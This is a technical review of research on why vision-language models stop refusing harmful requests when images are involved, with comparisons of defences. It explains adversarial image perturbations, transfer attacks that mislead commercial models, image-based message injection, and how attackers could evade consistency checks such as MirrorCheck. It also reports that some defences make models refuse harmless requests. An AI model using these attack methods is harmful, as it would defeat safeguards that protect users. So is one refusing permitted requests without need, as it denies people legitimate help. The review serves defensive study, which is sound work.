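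Rashid and colleagues propose extending ordinary safety training to harm divided among several inputs. Collecting new human judgements on a large set of divided images would be very expensive, so they reuse existing judgements of the whole images. If people preferred a refusal when they saw the whole image, training treats a refusal as the preferred answer to the divided versions too. They report that this made models safer on divided inputs and conclude that developers could close the gap through safety training. Harmless images would need the same treatment. Otherwise, a model could learn to associate several images in a row with danger, and then refuse to help someone who had photographed a long medicine label in three parts.

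## Why refusals learned on text weaken on images

Developers of early open vision-language models started with a language model that already refused many harmful requests, attached an image encoder, and trained the combination on ordinary picture tasks with few harmful examples. The finished models often answered requests that the language model alone would have refused. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) proposed that this happens because the language model learns to refuse when its internal states are in the region that text occupies, and an image moves them out of that region.

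One test used requests that are plainly harmful from the wording alone. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the requests as plain text, but to 61.5% when each came with a harmless photograph. The rate was 56.9% with a blank image, 57.2% with a photograph covered in random noise, and 5.5% with a written caption in place of the photograph. The presence of an image evidently mattered far more than its content. The model's internal states also fell into separate groups depending on whether the input included an image, much like the modality gap between image and text embeddings.

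### Three ways for a refusal to fail

Suppose a user sends a photograph of a cough syrup for adults, asks how much to give a four-year-old, and gets the adult dose. The model may have missed the words "Adults only". It may have read them without connecting them to the need for a warning. Or the presence of an image may have shifted the model's state as a whole, so that it would have given the dose even if the user had typed "this syrup is for adults only" and attached a picture of a beach. LLaVA's failures with blank images are good evidence that an image's mere presence has some effect, because a blank image contains no hazard to miss.

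How an image shifts a model's internal refusal score determines whether a fixed correction can restore its refusals. Suppose a model refuses when the score reaches 5, and that in plain text harmful requests score 8 and harmless ones 2. If an image lowers every score by 4, harmful requests score 4 and the model answers them, but adding 4 to every score restores the original behavior. If the image instead moves all scores to about 4, no fixed correction works, because any increase large enough to make the model refuse harmful requests would make it refuse harmless ones too.

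An image can also raise every score by 4, which would make the model refuse harmless requests. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports a similar effect. Strengthening a refusal signal learned from text made models safer on images and video, but the mismatch between modalities also made them refuse safe inputs until the researchers re-centred the models' internal states.

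### Newer models and blank images

The blank-image effect has mostly disappeared in newer models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten models with 472 harmful requests. They also tried a neutral question paired with either a harmful picture or an image of the harmful request written out as text. The table shows refusal rates, in percent, for six of the models.

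| Model | Harmful request, no image | Harmful request, blank image | Neutral question, harmful picture | Neutral question, harmful words in picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

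The original finding that any picture disables refusals no longer holds for these ten models. A blank image lowered the refusal rate by at most 7.4 points, and in Qwen3-VL-2B it raised the rate by 10 points. Models usually refuse the tested requests as text, so an image might still change whether they refuse borderline ones.

The remaining weakness is in refusing harmful content that is depicted rather than written. All ten models refused harmful words in a picture more often than harmful pictures without words. The models receive both as visual tokens, so modality alone can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues suggest that reading the words activates the refusals the model learned on text. The difference may also be partly because a written request is more explicit than a photograph of the same activity.

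### Hazards that models see but do not act on

In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues use "cross-modal safety drift" for cases in which an image makes a harmless-sounding question dangerous. In their pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the hazard was in the words, but only 53.3% when it was in the image. The second figure equals the model's score on SIUO, a benchmark that pairs images and text that are harmless alone but harmful together. If the 53.3% comes from SIUO, part of the drop reflects the difficulty of combining image and text, in addition to the change of modality.

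The researchers then inspected 200 of the model's failures, half from SIUO and half from VLSBench, where the image itself is unsafe. In 37% of them, the answer ignored the hazard. For example, the model gave general tips on clear communication under pressure without mentioning that the woman in the picture was pointing a gun at someone. In the other 63%, the model responded to the risky element but missed what it meant for safety. In one case, it corrected a user who had called a pistol a "mechanical item", then gave general advice on swapping its parts.

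The 37% is probably an upper limit on unseen hazards in this sample, because a model can detect a gun without mentioning it. The split therefore suggests that most of these failures occur after perception.

Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts* by testing perception and judgement separately. They collected about 1,500 images of 75 unsafe concepts, such as swastikas and assaults, and presented the concepts to eight models as images and as text. Most models recognised the concepts accurately but sometimes classified them as safe. The open models were consistently worse at telling safe concepts from unsafe ones in images than in text. Reinforcement learning with rewards based directly on the models' answers improved their judgement of images while preserving their general abilities. It worked better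 than training on example answers or on preferences between answers.

Xiao and colleagues also looked for the cause in the model's attention. In the layers where refusals form, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to the text, while visual tokens with a harmful meaning received only 2.98% of the attention to the image. They conclude that the model attends too little to visual hazards.

However, these percentages have different denominators. If attention were spread evenly, two harmful words in a question of twelve would get 17% of the text's share, and a pistol covering 23 of 768 visual tokens would get 3% of the image's share. It would be better to divide each share by the fraction of tokens involved. The comparison is also between text requests the model refused and image requests it failed to refuse, so it can't show how attention differs when the model does refuse a pictured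 hazard.

Another of their experiments paired each of 300 unsafe images with two versions of the same request, one that stated the hazard in words and one that left it to the image. Inside both Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B, the two versions had similar positions on an axis for general meaning but clearly different positions on an axis for refusal. Every input included an image, so the presence of an image can't explain this difference. Stating the hazard in words made refusal more likely.

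### Conflicting evidence from probes

Two other studies seem to disagree about whether models recognise harm once an image is present. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, trained linear probes to separate safe from unsafe requests inside LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. The probes were about 90% accurate when a caption replaced the image, but only about 65% with the image. A probe trained on the text versions and applied to the image versions classified about 95% of the safe requests and 70% of the unsafe ones as safe.

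In that last result, the images seem to have shifted requests towards the "safe" side, but they must also have made safe and unsafe requests harder to tell apart. A uniform shift would leave the two kinds of request as far apart as before, so a probe trained afresh on the image versions would recover its accuracy, but it reached only 65%. These older models may have failed to detect some hazards in the images. The captions may exaggerate the difference, because the model that wrote them was given the request and could name the relevant danger.

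Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, conclude instead that models recognise the harm but fail to refuse. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and two other models, they could separate harmless requests, refused harmful requests and answered harmful requests almost perfectly from the middle layers onwards. Many of the harmful answers contained warnings about risk or illegality. Wei's team object that tests like Zou's move the hazard into the image, where abstract harms such as fraud are hard to depict.

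The two results are compatible because the hazards were in different places. Wei's main tests kept the harmful intent in the text and added an image, so they show that a model can still recognise harmful text when an image is present. They provide much less evidence about whether it recognises a hazard in a photograph. The near-perfect separation between refused and answered requests is also unsurprising, since the model's state just before it answers probably already reflects whether it will refuse.

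### Where refusals form inside the model

Li and colleagues searched for the neurons that cause refusals, where a neuron is a single number in the language model's internal computation. They replaced each candidate's value with its average over safe requests and measured how much this lowered the model's probability of starting its answer with a refusal. Because other neurons can take over when some are switched off, they repeated the search up to three times, each time with the neurons they had already found kept switched off.

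With harmful text, the search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total or less. With harmful pictures and a neutral question, it found between zero and nine, and switching those off had no consistent effect on new pictures. Switching off the neurons found with text reduced refusals of harmful written requests by 43 percentage points on average, and refusals of harmful pictures by 20 points, from an average of 65%. Some refusals of pictures therefore depend on neurons that also contribute to refusals of text. The pattern was similar in models trained on images and text together from the start.

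Li's team call these neurons the dominant refusal pathway, but the averages obscure large differences between models. With the neurons switched off, Qwen3-VL-8B still refused 87% of harmful written requests and Qwen3.5-9B refused 90%. In some other models, switching them off mostly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot" without changing the decision to refuse.

### Shifting representations at run time

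The earliest repairs tried to move the model's states back towards the text region. The method that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, CMRM (Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation), runs the model on the text alone and on the text with a meaningless image. The difference between the two internal states estimates the effect of having an image at all. The method then adds this difference to the state for the real input:

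$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{corrected}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{image}} + \alpha\,(\mathbf{h}_{\text{text}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{blank}})$$

The strength α is usually 1, and the correction applies to the last token of the prompt in every layer. One can compute the difference separately for each input or use the main direction of change across a dataset, which takes less compute.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the separate version cut unsafe answers to harmful written requests paired with photographs from 61.5% to 3.2%, and the dataset version cut them to 5.4%. The model lost about two points on ScienceQA, a school science test with pictures. At α = 2, the correction pushed the states so far that the model malfunctioned.

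The correction works on blank images partly because of how it is defined. If the real image is blank and α is 1, applying the correction at a single layer restores exactly the text-only state. The correction contains no information about hazards in the picture, so there is little reason to expect it to help with those.

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) later tested CMRM and their own method, REGAP, on a similar LLaVA model in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers. The HADES benchmark pairs harmful requests with related photographs, while the other two benchmarks put harmful content in the image as text.

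| Method | HADES, real photographs | MM-SafetyBench, writing | FigStep | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, text only | 26.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 12.4 |
| No defence | 68.3 | 30.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 |
| CMRM | 53.1 | 32.8 | 62.8 | 45.2 |
| REGAP | 52.0 | 25.9 | 58.8 | 44.8 |

CMRM helped with the photographs but made the model slightly less safe on the two tests with writing in the picture.

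*VLM-GUARD* (2025) strengthens the danger signal instead. It compares the language model's internal states on harmful and harmless questions to find the directions that separate them. When the state for a new request points towards the harmful side, the method amplifies that part. Attacks with a blank image succeeded against LLaVA 34% of the time without the defence and 6% with it. For plain text the rate fell from 15% to 4%, so the method made the model more cautious in general as well as narrowing the gap between modalities. The paper measured answer quality by how predictable the wording was, so a fluent refusal of a harmless question would score well.

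Zou and colleagues' method, ShiftDC, is more selective than CMRM. It compares the state for an image with the state for its caption and removes only the part of the difference that points from unsafe towards safe. It keeps the rest, which should hold most of the model's information about the picture.

### Aligning image and text during training

Developers can also try to bring a model's image and text states together in advance through training. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested models on 20,531 images in seven categories, including pornography, knives and alcohol, and on captions of the same images. When asked to describe the harmful content, Qwen-VL-Chat refused for 86.9% of the gun captions but only 5.7% of the gun images.

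The model's states for an image and its caption also differed considerably in the layers where refusals form. When the researchers added the caption's average state to the image's tokens in those layers, the model refused more often. They take this as evidence that the mismatch causes the failure to refuse, but the added state also encodes the danger described in the text, which could trigger refusals without improving how the model represents the image.

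Their remedy, text-guided alignment, adds a loss during training on ordinary image tasks. For each image, another model writes a caption and a search system retrieves a loosely related text. The model receives the retrieved text along with the image, and the extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \sum_{j}\Big[-\cos(\bar I_j,\bar C_j) + \log\big(1+e^{\cos(\bar R_j,\bar C_j)-\cos(\bar I_j,\bar C_j)}\big)\Big]$$

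Here $\bar I_j$, $\bar C_j$ and $\bar R_j$ are the average states of the image, caption and retrieved text in layer j. The first term rewards similarity between the image and its caption. The second penalises the model if the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is, which prevents the image states from simply duplicating those of the retrieved text.

The trained model refused 9% to 31% of the images, depending on the category, which is about half to three-quarters of the rate at which the underlying language model refused the captions. A comparable LLaVA model refused less than 2% of the images in every category. The trained model's scores on general image tasks held up. But more refusals are probably not an improvement in every category, since most people who ask for a description of a photograph of a knife or a glass of wine have a good reason.

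REGAP intervenes earlier, while developers train only the projector. It adds the average squared distance between every visual token $v_a$ and every word embedding $t_b$ in the caption. With m visual tokens, n words and an average word embedding $\bar t$, this distance splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a,b}\lVert v_a-t_b\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a}\lVert v_a-\bar t\,\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}\lVert t_b-\bar t\,\rVert^2$$

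The language model stays frozen at this stage, so the last term is constant, and the loss can only pull every visual token towards the average of the caption's word vectors. It doesn't match "5 ml" to the patches that show it, although Yang and colleagues describe it as fine-grained matching. Only the ordinary captioning loss keeps the tokens distinct.

On LLaVA, REGAP lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 50.4% to 44.8%. Most of the drop came from harmful requests paired with images, but REGAP made almost no difference on FigStep, where the image contains the request. The average score on ten general tests fell from 49.6 to 48.5, with the largest loss, 2.6 points, on a test of reading text in images. That loss would be consistent with a method that pulls visual tokens together, although differences this small may also be noise. The rate of unsafe answers fell further on ShareGPT4V,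 another open model, from 39.5% to 30.6%.

### Transferring the danger signal from text

Xiao and colleagues' method, safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT), takes the danger signal from requests the model refuses and applies it to those it fails to refuse. For each layer and token position, SRT takes the model's average internal state for harmful written requests it refuses and subtracts the average for risky image-text requests it answers. Each result is a candidate direction that can be added to the model's states to raise the odds of a refusal. SRT picks the candidate whose increase on risky requests exceeds its increase on harmless ones by the most.

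The chosen directions lie just before the layers where refusals form. Further training adjusts only the direction, preserving its effect on risky requests while minimising changes to the model's states and answers on harmless ones. The training takes about 30 minutes on four graphics processors. At run time, the method adds the same direction to every input, which barely slows the model.

The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers that are unsafe. The two HoliSafe columns separate cases where only the image is unsafe from those where only the text is.

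| Method | SIUO | VLSBench | FigStep | HoliSafe, unsafe image | HoliSafe, unsafe text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 34.1 | 28.6 | 92.5 | 33.3 |
| ShiftDC | 42.5 | 35.1 | 22.8 | 80.6 | 42.2 |
| SRT | 19.8 | 1.5 | 8.2 | 64.5 | 8.0 |

SRT learned its direction from 300 VLSBench cases, so the 1.5% may make it look better than it is. But when Xiao's team used SIUO cases instead, the rate on VLSBench was still only 3.2%. The HoliSafe figures come from a search for refusal phrases and may count some helpful warnings as unsafe, but a model that misses nearly two-thirds of unsafe images by this measure is still far from fixed.

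A direction that is the same for every input contains no information about what a particular picture shows, so if the model then warns about a specific hazard, it must already have had some information about that hazard. This fits the 63% of failures in which the model mentioned the risky element and carried on.

Two results argue against the alternative explanation that SRT makes the model refuse more or less everything. The share of SIUO answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, and scores on three general tests hardly changed. However, the harmless examples in SRT's training came from one of those three tests, and none of the three focuses on harmless questions about alarming pictures, where needless refusals are most likely. With SRT, the model declined to give any communication advice for the scene with the gun, which is not obviously better than the original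 answer for someone caught in such a situation.

SRT also requires a model that reliably refuses harmful text, since otherwise there is no signal to transfer.

### Does a wider gap cause unsafe answers?

Yang and colleagues measured the gap between image and text tokens in five models by comparing the average and spread of the two groups in every layer. Models with a larger gap gave more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.71. The gap measured after the projector's training correlated slightly more strongly with unsafe answers, at 0.78.

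With five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so both results could be due to chance. Two of the models are versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the five aren't fully independent. The models also differ in training data and architecture, which could affect both the gap and safety. The correlation alone is therefore weak evidence that the gap affects safety.

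REGAP provides better evidence because it changes the gap within a given model. Unsafe answers fell in all three models that Yang's team trained this way. But the extra loss also changes the visual tokens in other ways, and the uneven results suggest that a smaller gap mainly helps the model keep refusing harmful text when an image is present.

The most direct test comes from Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, who worked with three models that accept images, audio and text. They estimated a refusal direction r from text, and a drift $g_{\text{raw}}$ from the average difference between multimodal and text versions of the same requests. They then removed from the drift everything that pointed along r, and subtracted the remainder from the model's state h:

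$$g = g_{\text{raw}} - \frac{g_{\text{raw}}^{\top} r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\, r, \qquad h' = h - \lambda g$$

Because g is perpendicular to r, the correction doesn't directly push the model towards refusing at the layer where it acts. Even so, attacks generally succeeded less often as λ increased, and refused and answered requests became easier to separate. Small corrections sometimes improved general performance, but large ones damaged it.

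In later layers, the correction raised the refusal signal much more for harmful inputs than for harmless ones. This suggests that it restored some ability to distinguish them, rather than only making the models more likely to refuse in general. The result is good evidence that the shift contributes to unsafe answers in these models.

An adaptive version corrects more strongly when a small trial correction raises the refusal signal. It lowered the success rate of attacks with images from 82.1% to 17.1% in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, but only from 83.8% to 48.5% in the larger Qwen3-Omni-30B. Either the correction captures only part of the shift, or other causes account for many of the failures.

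ShiftDC's results also vary by model. In Guo's tests, it reduced attack success with images by about 30 points in both Qwen models. In Xiao's tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, it improved results on some benchmarks and worsened them on others, including those with harmful text. The shift probably matters more in some models than in others, so a developer would have to measure its effect on a particular model before relying on a correction.

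## Small image changes that break the match with text, and checks that detect them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change a model's output. A perturbed photograph of a cough syrup label can look unchanged to a person while a vision-language model describes it as a bottle of shampoo. Because a human reviewer is unlikely to notice the perturbation, several defences check for its effects instead, such as a caption that no longer fits the picture.

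### How small changes add up

Models like CLIP judge a match by comparing vectors, and every colour value in an image has some influence on the result. Let s be the right caption's lead over a wrong one, meaning the difference between their similarities to the image. If an attacker changes colour value i by a small amount δ_i, the lead changes by roughly

$$\Delta s \approx \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i$$

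where w_i is how strongly the lead responds to that value. If no value may change by more than ε, the largest possible change is ε times the sum of all the |w_i|. The attacker reaches it by moving every value in its most damaging direction.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose that changing any one of them by a single step on the 0 to 255 scale moves the correct caption's lead in similarity over a wrong one by 0.000002. If every value changes by one step in the damaging direction, the lead falls by 0.30, enough to overturn a lead of 0.20. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the lead typically moves by about 0.0008. A deliberate change can therefore flip the match even though ordinary camera noise of the same size does little harm. In real encoders the effects add up this way only for small changes, but the principle is the same.

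Small image changes can severely damage matching. In *Robust Vision-Language Models via Tensor Decomposition*, Patel, Allie and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, and the correct match came first only 7.5% of the time. Filtering noise from the encoder's internal vectors raised this to 19.8%. Chowers and colleagues argued that the modality gap can make such matches even more fragile. A perturbation also changes the patch vectors that assistants such as LLaVA use.

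### What the attacker knows

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the output, while one who can only send queries has to estimate this from the responses. In a transfer attack, the attacker never queries the target, but builds the image using an openly available encoder and hopes that it also works on the target.

Attacks are much more effective when the attacker has the model's weights. Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about photographs. Its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 44.5% when the attacker had the weights, but only to between 75% and 79% under three attacks that did not use them.

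Attacks made for one image encoder can work on another because encoders learn from similar pictures and captions and come to rely on similar features. *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) provides some evidence for this. In four image encoders, attacks weakened the strongest patterns that distinguish one patch of an image from another, and the more successful attacks weakened them more. An image that erases these patterns in one encoder has a fair chance of erasing them in another.

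### Matching regions transfers better than matching the whole

Many transfer attacks alter a photograph to match a different picture, so that the target model describes the second picture. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared matching the image as a whole with matching it region by region. Whole-image matching brought the two pictures closest together in the attackers' own encoders but had the lowest success rate on commercial models, where region-level matching worked far better.

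The researchers conclude that whole-image matching overfits to the encoders used to build the attack. That would fit the evidence that separately trained models share neighbours but not exact distances, since a final small gain in closeness in one embedding space may not carry over to another. Region-level matching also puts recognisable detail in many parts of the image, which a language model that receives separate visual tokens can detect.

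The table shows the percentage of 100 images on which the attack worked. In the first column, an attack succeeds if an AI judge rates the similarity between the model's descriptions of the altered image and the intended picture above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other columns judge success using keywords that people assigned to the intended picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake".

| Model | Descriptions judged similar | At least one keyword | More than half | All keywords |
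|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 82 | 54 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78 | 75 | 53 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 31 | 18 | 3 |

The 95% for GPT-4o therefore mostly reflects partial success, since the attack usually planted something from the intended picture but rarely all of it. Even so, the best earlier attack in the comparison reached only 42% on GPT-4o by the first measure.

Extra reasoning gave no clear protection. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on OpenAI's o1. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it succeeded 35% of the time with extended thinking and 37% without it. The likely reason is that these models reason in text, after the image encoder has produced misleading tokens.

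### Breaking the match without choosing a replacement

An attacker may be satisfied with any wrong description from the model. Li, Yang and colleagues built a transfer attack of this kind, which weakens the distinctive features of the image and reduces the image's match with its caption. Across seven open models, caption quality fell by an average of 58.37%, and accuracy on questions about the images fell by 31.63%.

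Both figures are relative changes, not success rates, so a caption score that dropped from 80 to about 33 would count as a 58.37% fall. In a separate count, 55.3% of the captions scored below half marks for agreement with the reference captions, compared with 36.9% under the best earlier attack. On clean images, more than 95% scored above half.

Caption scores also fell for closed models, from 84.5 to 42.1 for GPT-5, from 81.3 to 44.0 for Claude 4.5 and from 85.0 to 39.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy on specific questions fell less, from 80.9% to 62.2% for GPT-5. Across the open models, accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on yes-or-no questions and 23 on counting questions, probably because counting depends more on fine detail.

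Two features of the study may make the attack look stronger than it is. The earlier attacks in the comparison aimed at a particular wrong description, which is harder than causing any error. The researchers also fitted part of their attack on the dataset that supplied the test images and its reference captions, so it might do less damage to unfamiliar images. The 58.37% figure reflects both weakened visual features and a broken match with the caption, so it doesn't measure the importance of cross-modal agreement alone.

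In the study, the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL had similar caption scores under attack, so a larger language model did not compensate for faulty visual tokens. The InternVL3 models with a 6-billion-parameter image encoder resisted attack much better than those with a 300-million-parameter encoder. The more resistant models also had larger language models, but the Qwen result suggests that the encoder explains their better resistance.

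### Disturbing an answer is easier than controlling it

An altered image can change a model's answer without producing the answer the attacker wanted. Liu and Lao (2026) argue in *VisInject* that many reported success rates of 60% to 80% for universal images, which are meant to work with any question, don't clearly separate these two outcomes. They therefore gave two separate scores to each pair of clean-image and altered-image answers.

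The first score, influence, measures how much the answer changed. A program compares the wording, and an AI judge rates the change as none, slight, substantial or complete. The second score, precise injection, measures whether the attacker's chosen message appears in the answer. The judge gives the top rating for a nearly word-for-word match, a middle rating for a close variant and a low rating for a fragment on the same theme. If the attacker wanted the model to ask for a card number, an answer that mentions an "account number" would get the middle rating.

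Across 6,615 pairs, the program found that 66.4% of the answers had changed, and the judge rated 46.6% as substantially or completely different. Only 50 answers (0.756%) contained anything related to the attacker's message, and two of those contained it nearly word for word. Most of the clearer cases involved documents or screenshots, where an address or account number would not seem unusual.

The 66.4% is an average over very different models. Three of the four changed their answers in 98.6% to 100% of pairs, while BLIP-2 never did. Without BLIP-2, the rates are 99.6% for changed answers and 1.1% for any trace of the message, so the gap between the two scores remains. The program compares each answer only with the answer to the clean image. A further comparison with the answer to an image with random noise would show how much of the rewording is due to the attack rather than to noise in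 general.

Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2 resists because it compresses each image into 32 vectors before the language model receives it. This compression doesn't protect it from every attack, since the one by Li, Yang and colleagues lowered a BLIP-2 model's caption score from 77.3 to 56.1. A score of exactly zero could also mean that the model tends to give the same short answers whatever the image.

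Liu and Lao's study makes a good case for reporting the two scores separately, but it doesn't show that the earlier success rates were wrong. Many of those rates measured whether a model dropped its refusals, which doesn't require it to output a particular message. Liu and Lao also tested only their own combination of two attacks, on four small models, and its second stage tends to blur the exact message. By contrast, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, report that imperceptible changes can control each word token of a model's output. The low injection rate therefore applies only to the attack Liu and Lao tested, and a better-fitted image can inject much more of the intended message.

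### Redrawing the image from its caption

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) is an early consistency check. The model captions the image, an image generator draws a new picture from the caption, and separate image encoders compare the two pictures. If a perturbation makes the model describe a dog as a boat, the new picture will show a boat. The system flags the original as attacked if the similarity falls below a threshold.

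The check assumes that the comparing encoders still recognise the dog. With BLIP-2 as the attacked model, the similarity between an image and its redrawn version was 0.64 to 0.74 for clean images and 0.32 to 0.56 for attacked images. The best version of MirrorCheck classified 94% to 99% of images correctly for BLIP-2, 85% for LLaVA and 67% for MiniGPT-4. Several other detectors reached 85% on MiniGPT-4.

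These accuracies come from equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and they combine missed attacks with false alarms. If 90% accuracy means that the check misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of clean images, and one image in 1,000 is an attack, the check would flag about 110 clean images for every attack it caught. The researchers also set the threshold where it best separated clean images from attacked ones, which a developer facing an unfamiliar attack could not do. The full procedure took about 15 seconds per image, although a faster setting cut this to 1.2 seconds with a small loss of accuracy.

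To resist attackers who know how it works, MirrorCheck picks its generator and encoders at random and slightly alters the encoders each time. Against an informed attacker, accuracy with the largest alterations rose from 71% with one encoder to 99% with ten. But the test used only ten image-target pairs, so it can't rule out a serious weakness. An attack that evaded detection a quarter of the time would still be caught on all ten pairs about 6% of the time. Web-agent detectors looked similarly strong until attackers adapted to them.

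### Asking the same question in different ways

Xu and colleagues designed paraphrase-decomposition-aggregation (PDA) to recover the right answer rather than flag the image. A language model rewrites the user's question in five ways and splits each version into three simple questions about visible facts. The vision-language model answers all 15, the language model combines each group of three answers into one, and PDA returns the majority answer. The language model never receives the image, so the perturbation cannot affect how it rewrites the questions.

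PDA assumes that a perturbation that makes one answer wrong leaves many simpler facts intact. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 75.4%, and accuracy was still 72% when the permitted pixel changes were four times as large.

The simpler questions must get better answers than the original one, because voting alone could not produce that gain. With two possible answers and five independent attempts, each right 44.5% of the time, the majority would be right only about 40% of the time. In practice, voting over repeated answers to the original question reached only 49%.

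PDA raises no alarms, so it has no false-alarm rate. The closest equivalent is how often it gets clean images wrong. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, rising from 86.2% to 87.1% in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA and falling from 88.6% to 87.9% in the 13-billion-parameter one. PDA takes 15.5 seconds per image instead of 4.5. Lighter versions take 5.5 to 10.5 seconds but recover less accuracy on LLaVA.

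Methods that need less computation provide much of the same protection, at least against an attacker who doesn't expect them. Compressing the image as a JPEG raised accuracy to 68%, apparently because compression destroys some of the finely tuned changes. Randomly varying the image raised it to 70%, and combining that with PDA raised it to 80%.

When the attacker knew about PDA and prepared for many possible rewordings, splits or both, accuracy was still 70% to 74%. The attack that prepared for both matches the real defence most closely, so it should have lowered accuracy the most, but it lowered it the least of the three. A stronger attack might therefore lower PDA's accuracy further.

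### Putting the image into words

*DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) uses a second description to judge whether a request is harmful. It isolates the main object, highlights the regions that a vision model relies on most and least, and extracts any written words. GPT-4o then describes the processed images. The protected model receives these descriptions with the user's request and must check whether the combination is harmful before it answers.

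This approach assumes that the descriptions mention the hazard and that the model refuses harmful text more reliably than harmful images. The table shows results, in percent, for attacks that put harmful content in a picture or in text inside the picture, and for 218 harmless requests.

| Defence | Attack success, MiniGPT-4 | Harmless refused, MiniGPT-4 | Attack success, LLaVA | Harmless refused, LLaVA |
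|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | – | 40.7 | – |
| ECSO | 43.0 | 3.9 | 35.1 | 3.2 |
| AdaShield-A (warnings in the prompt) | 8.1 | 13.1 | 0.2 | 28.2 |
| DefenSee | 1.4 | 12.2 | 0.1 | 13.8 |

On LLaVA, warnings in the prompt stopped the attacks almost as well as DefenSee did, but caused twice as many needless refusals. DefenSee still refused about one harmless request in eight. Some of its apparent success may be excessive caution, because the attack benchmark includes requests for legal, financial and health advice, where a careful answer can be better than a refusal. The average response took 6.7 seconds with DefenSee, compared with 5.2 without a defence.

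Wang and colleagues leave pixel perturbations to future work. DefenSee might help against these, since an image built to fool LLaVA may not fool GPT-4o. But the region-level attack often did fool GPT-4o, and a perturbation that does so could corrupt the descriptions too. To save time, DefenSee first compares each input's embedding with stored harmful and harmless examples, and skips the full check if the input looks harmless. An attacker who knows about this first step could target it, because perturbations change an image's embedding.

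### Encoders trained on perturbed images

Developers can also make the image encoder itself less sensitive to small changes. In adversarial training, they repeatedly search for the small changes that most disrupt the current encoder's output, then adjust the encoder so that its output on the changed image stays correct or close to its output on the original. This adds no time to each answer, but the training takes a lot of computation and the method relies on future perturbations resembling those used in training.

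Xu and colleagues compared two such encoders, TeCoA and FARE, with PDA on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about photographs.

| Defence | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 44.5 |
| TeCoA | 78.7 | 68.9 |
| FARE | 82.8 | 70.3 |
| PDA | 87.1 | 75.4 |

FARE lowers accuracy by 3.4 points on clean images and raises it by 25.8 points on attacked ones. Average accuracy therefore improves only if more than about 12% of the images are attacks, far more than most services would expect. A developer may still use FARE, because one successful attack on a medical or driving system can do much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

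Li, Yang and colleagues found that defended models had a larger drop in scores on clean images. Their undefended LLaVA model scored 82.0 for captions of clean images and 43.0 under their attack. Two adversarially trained LLaVA variants scored about 68.5 on clean images, and 62.6 and 66.9 under attack. Other differences between the models may explain some of the drop on clean images. In the variant that scored 66.9, the projector was also trained together with the robust encoder, so making the connection to the language model more robust may help too.

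Neither kind of encoder raises alarms or refuses requests, so the harm to clean images is measured by the drop in performance on them rather than by a false-alarm rate. An attacker who knows about the defence also gains less than against a run-time check, because adversarial training already uses attacks built with the encoder's own weights.

### When both readings are wrong together

A consistency check measures whether two readings of an input agree, so it can miss an error that both share. MirrorCheck detects an altered photograph of a dog when the attacked model describes a boat but the encoders used for comparison still recognise a dog. If the perturbation also fools those encoders, their embeddings of the photograph and of the boat image generated from the description will be similar, and the check will pass the photograph.

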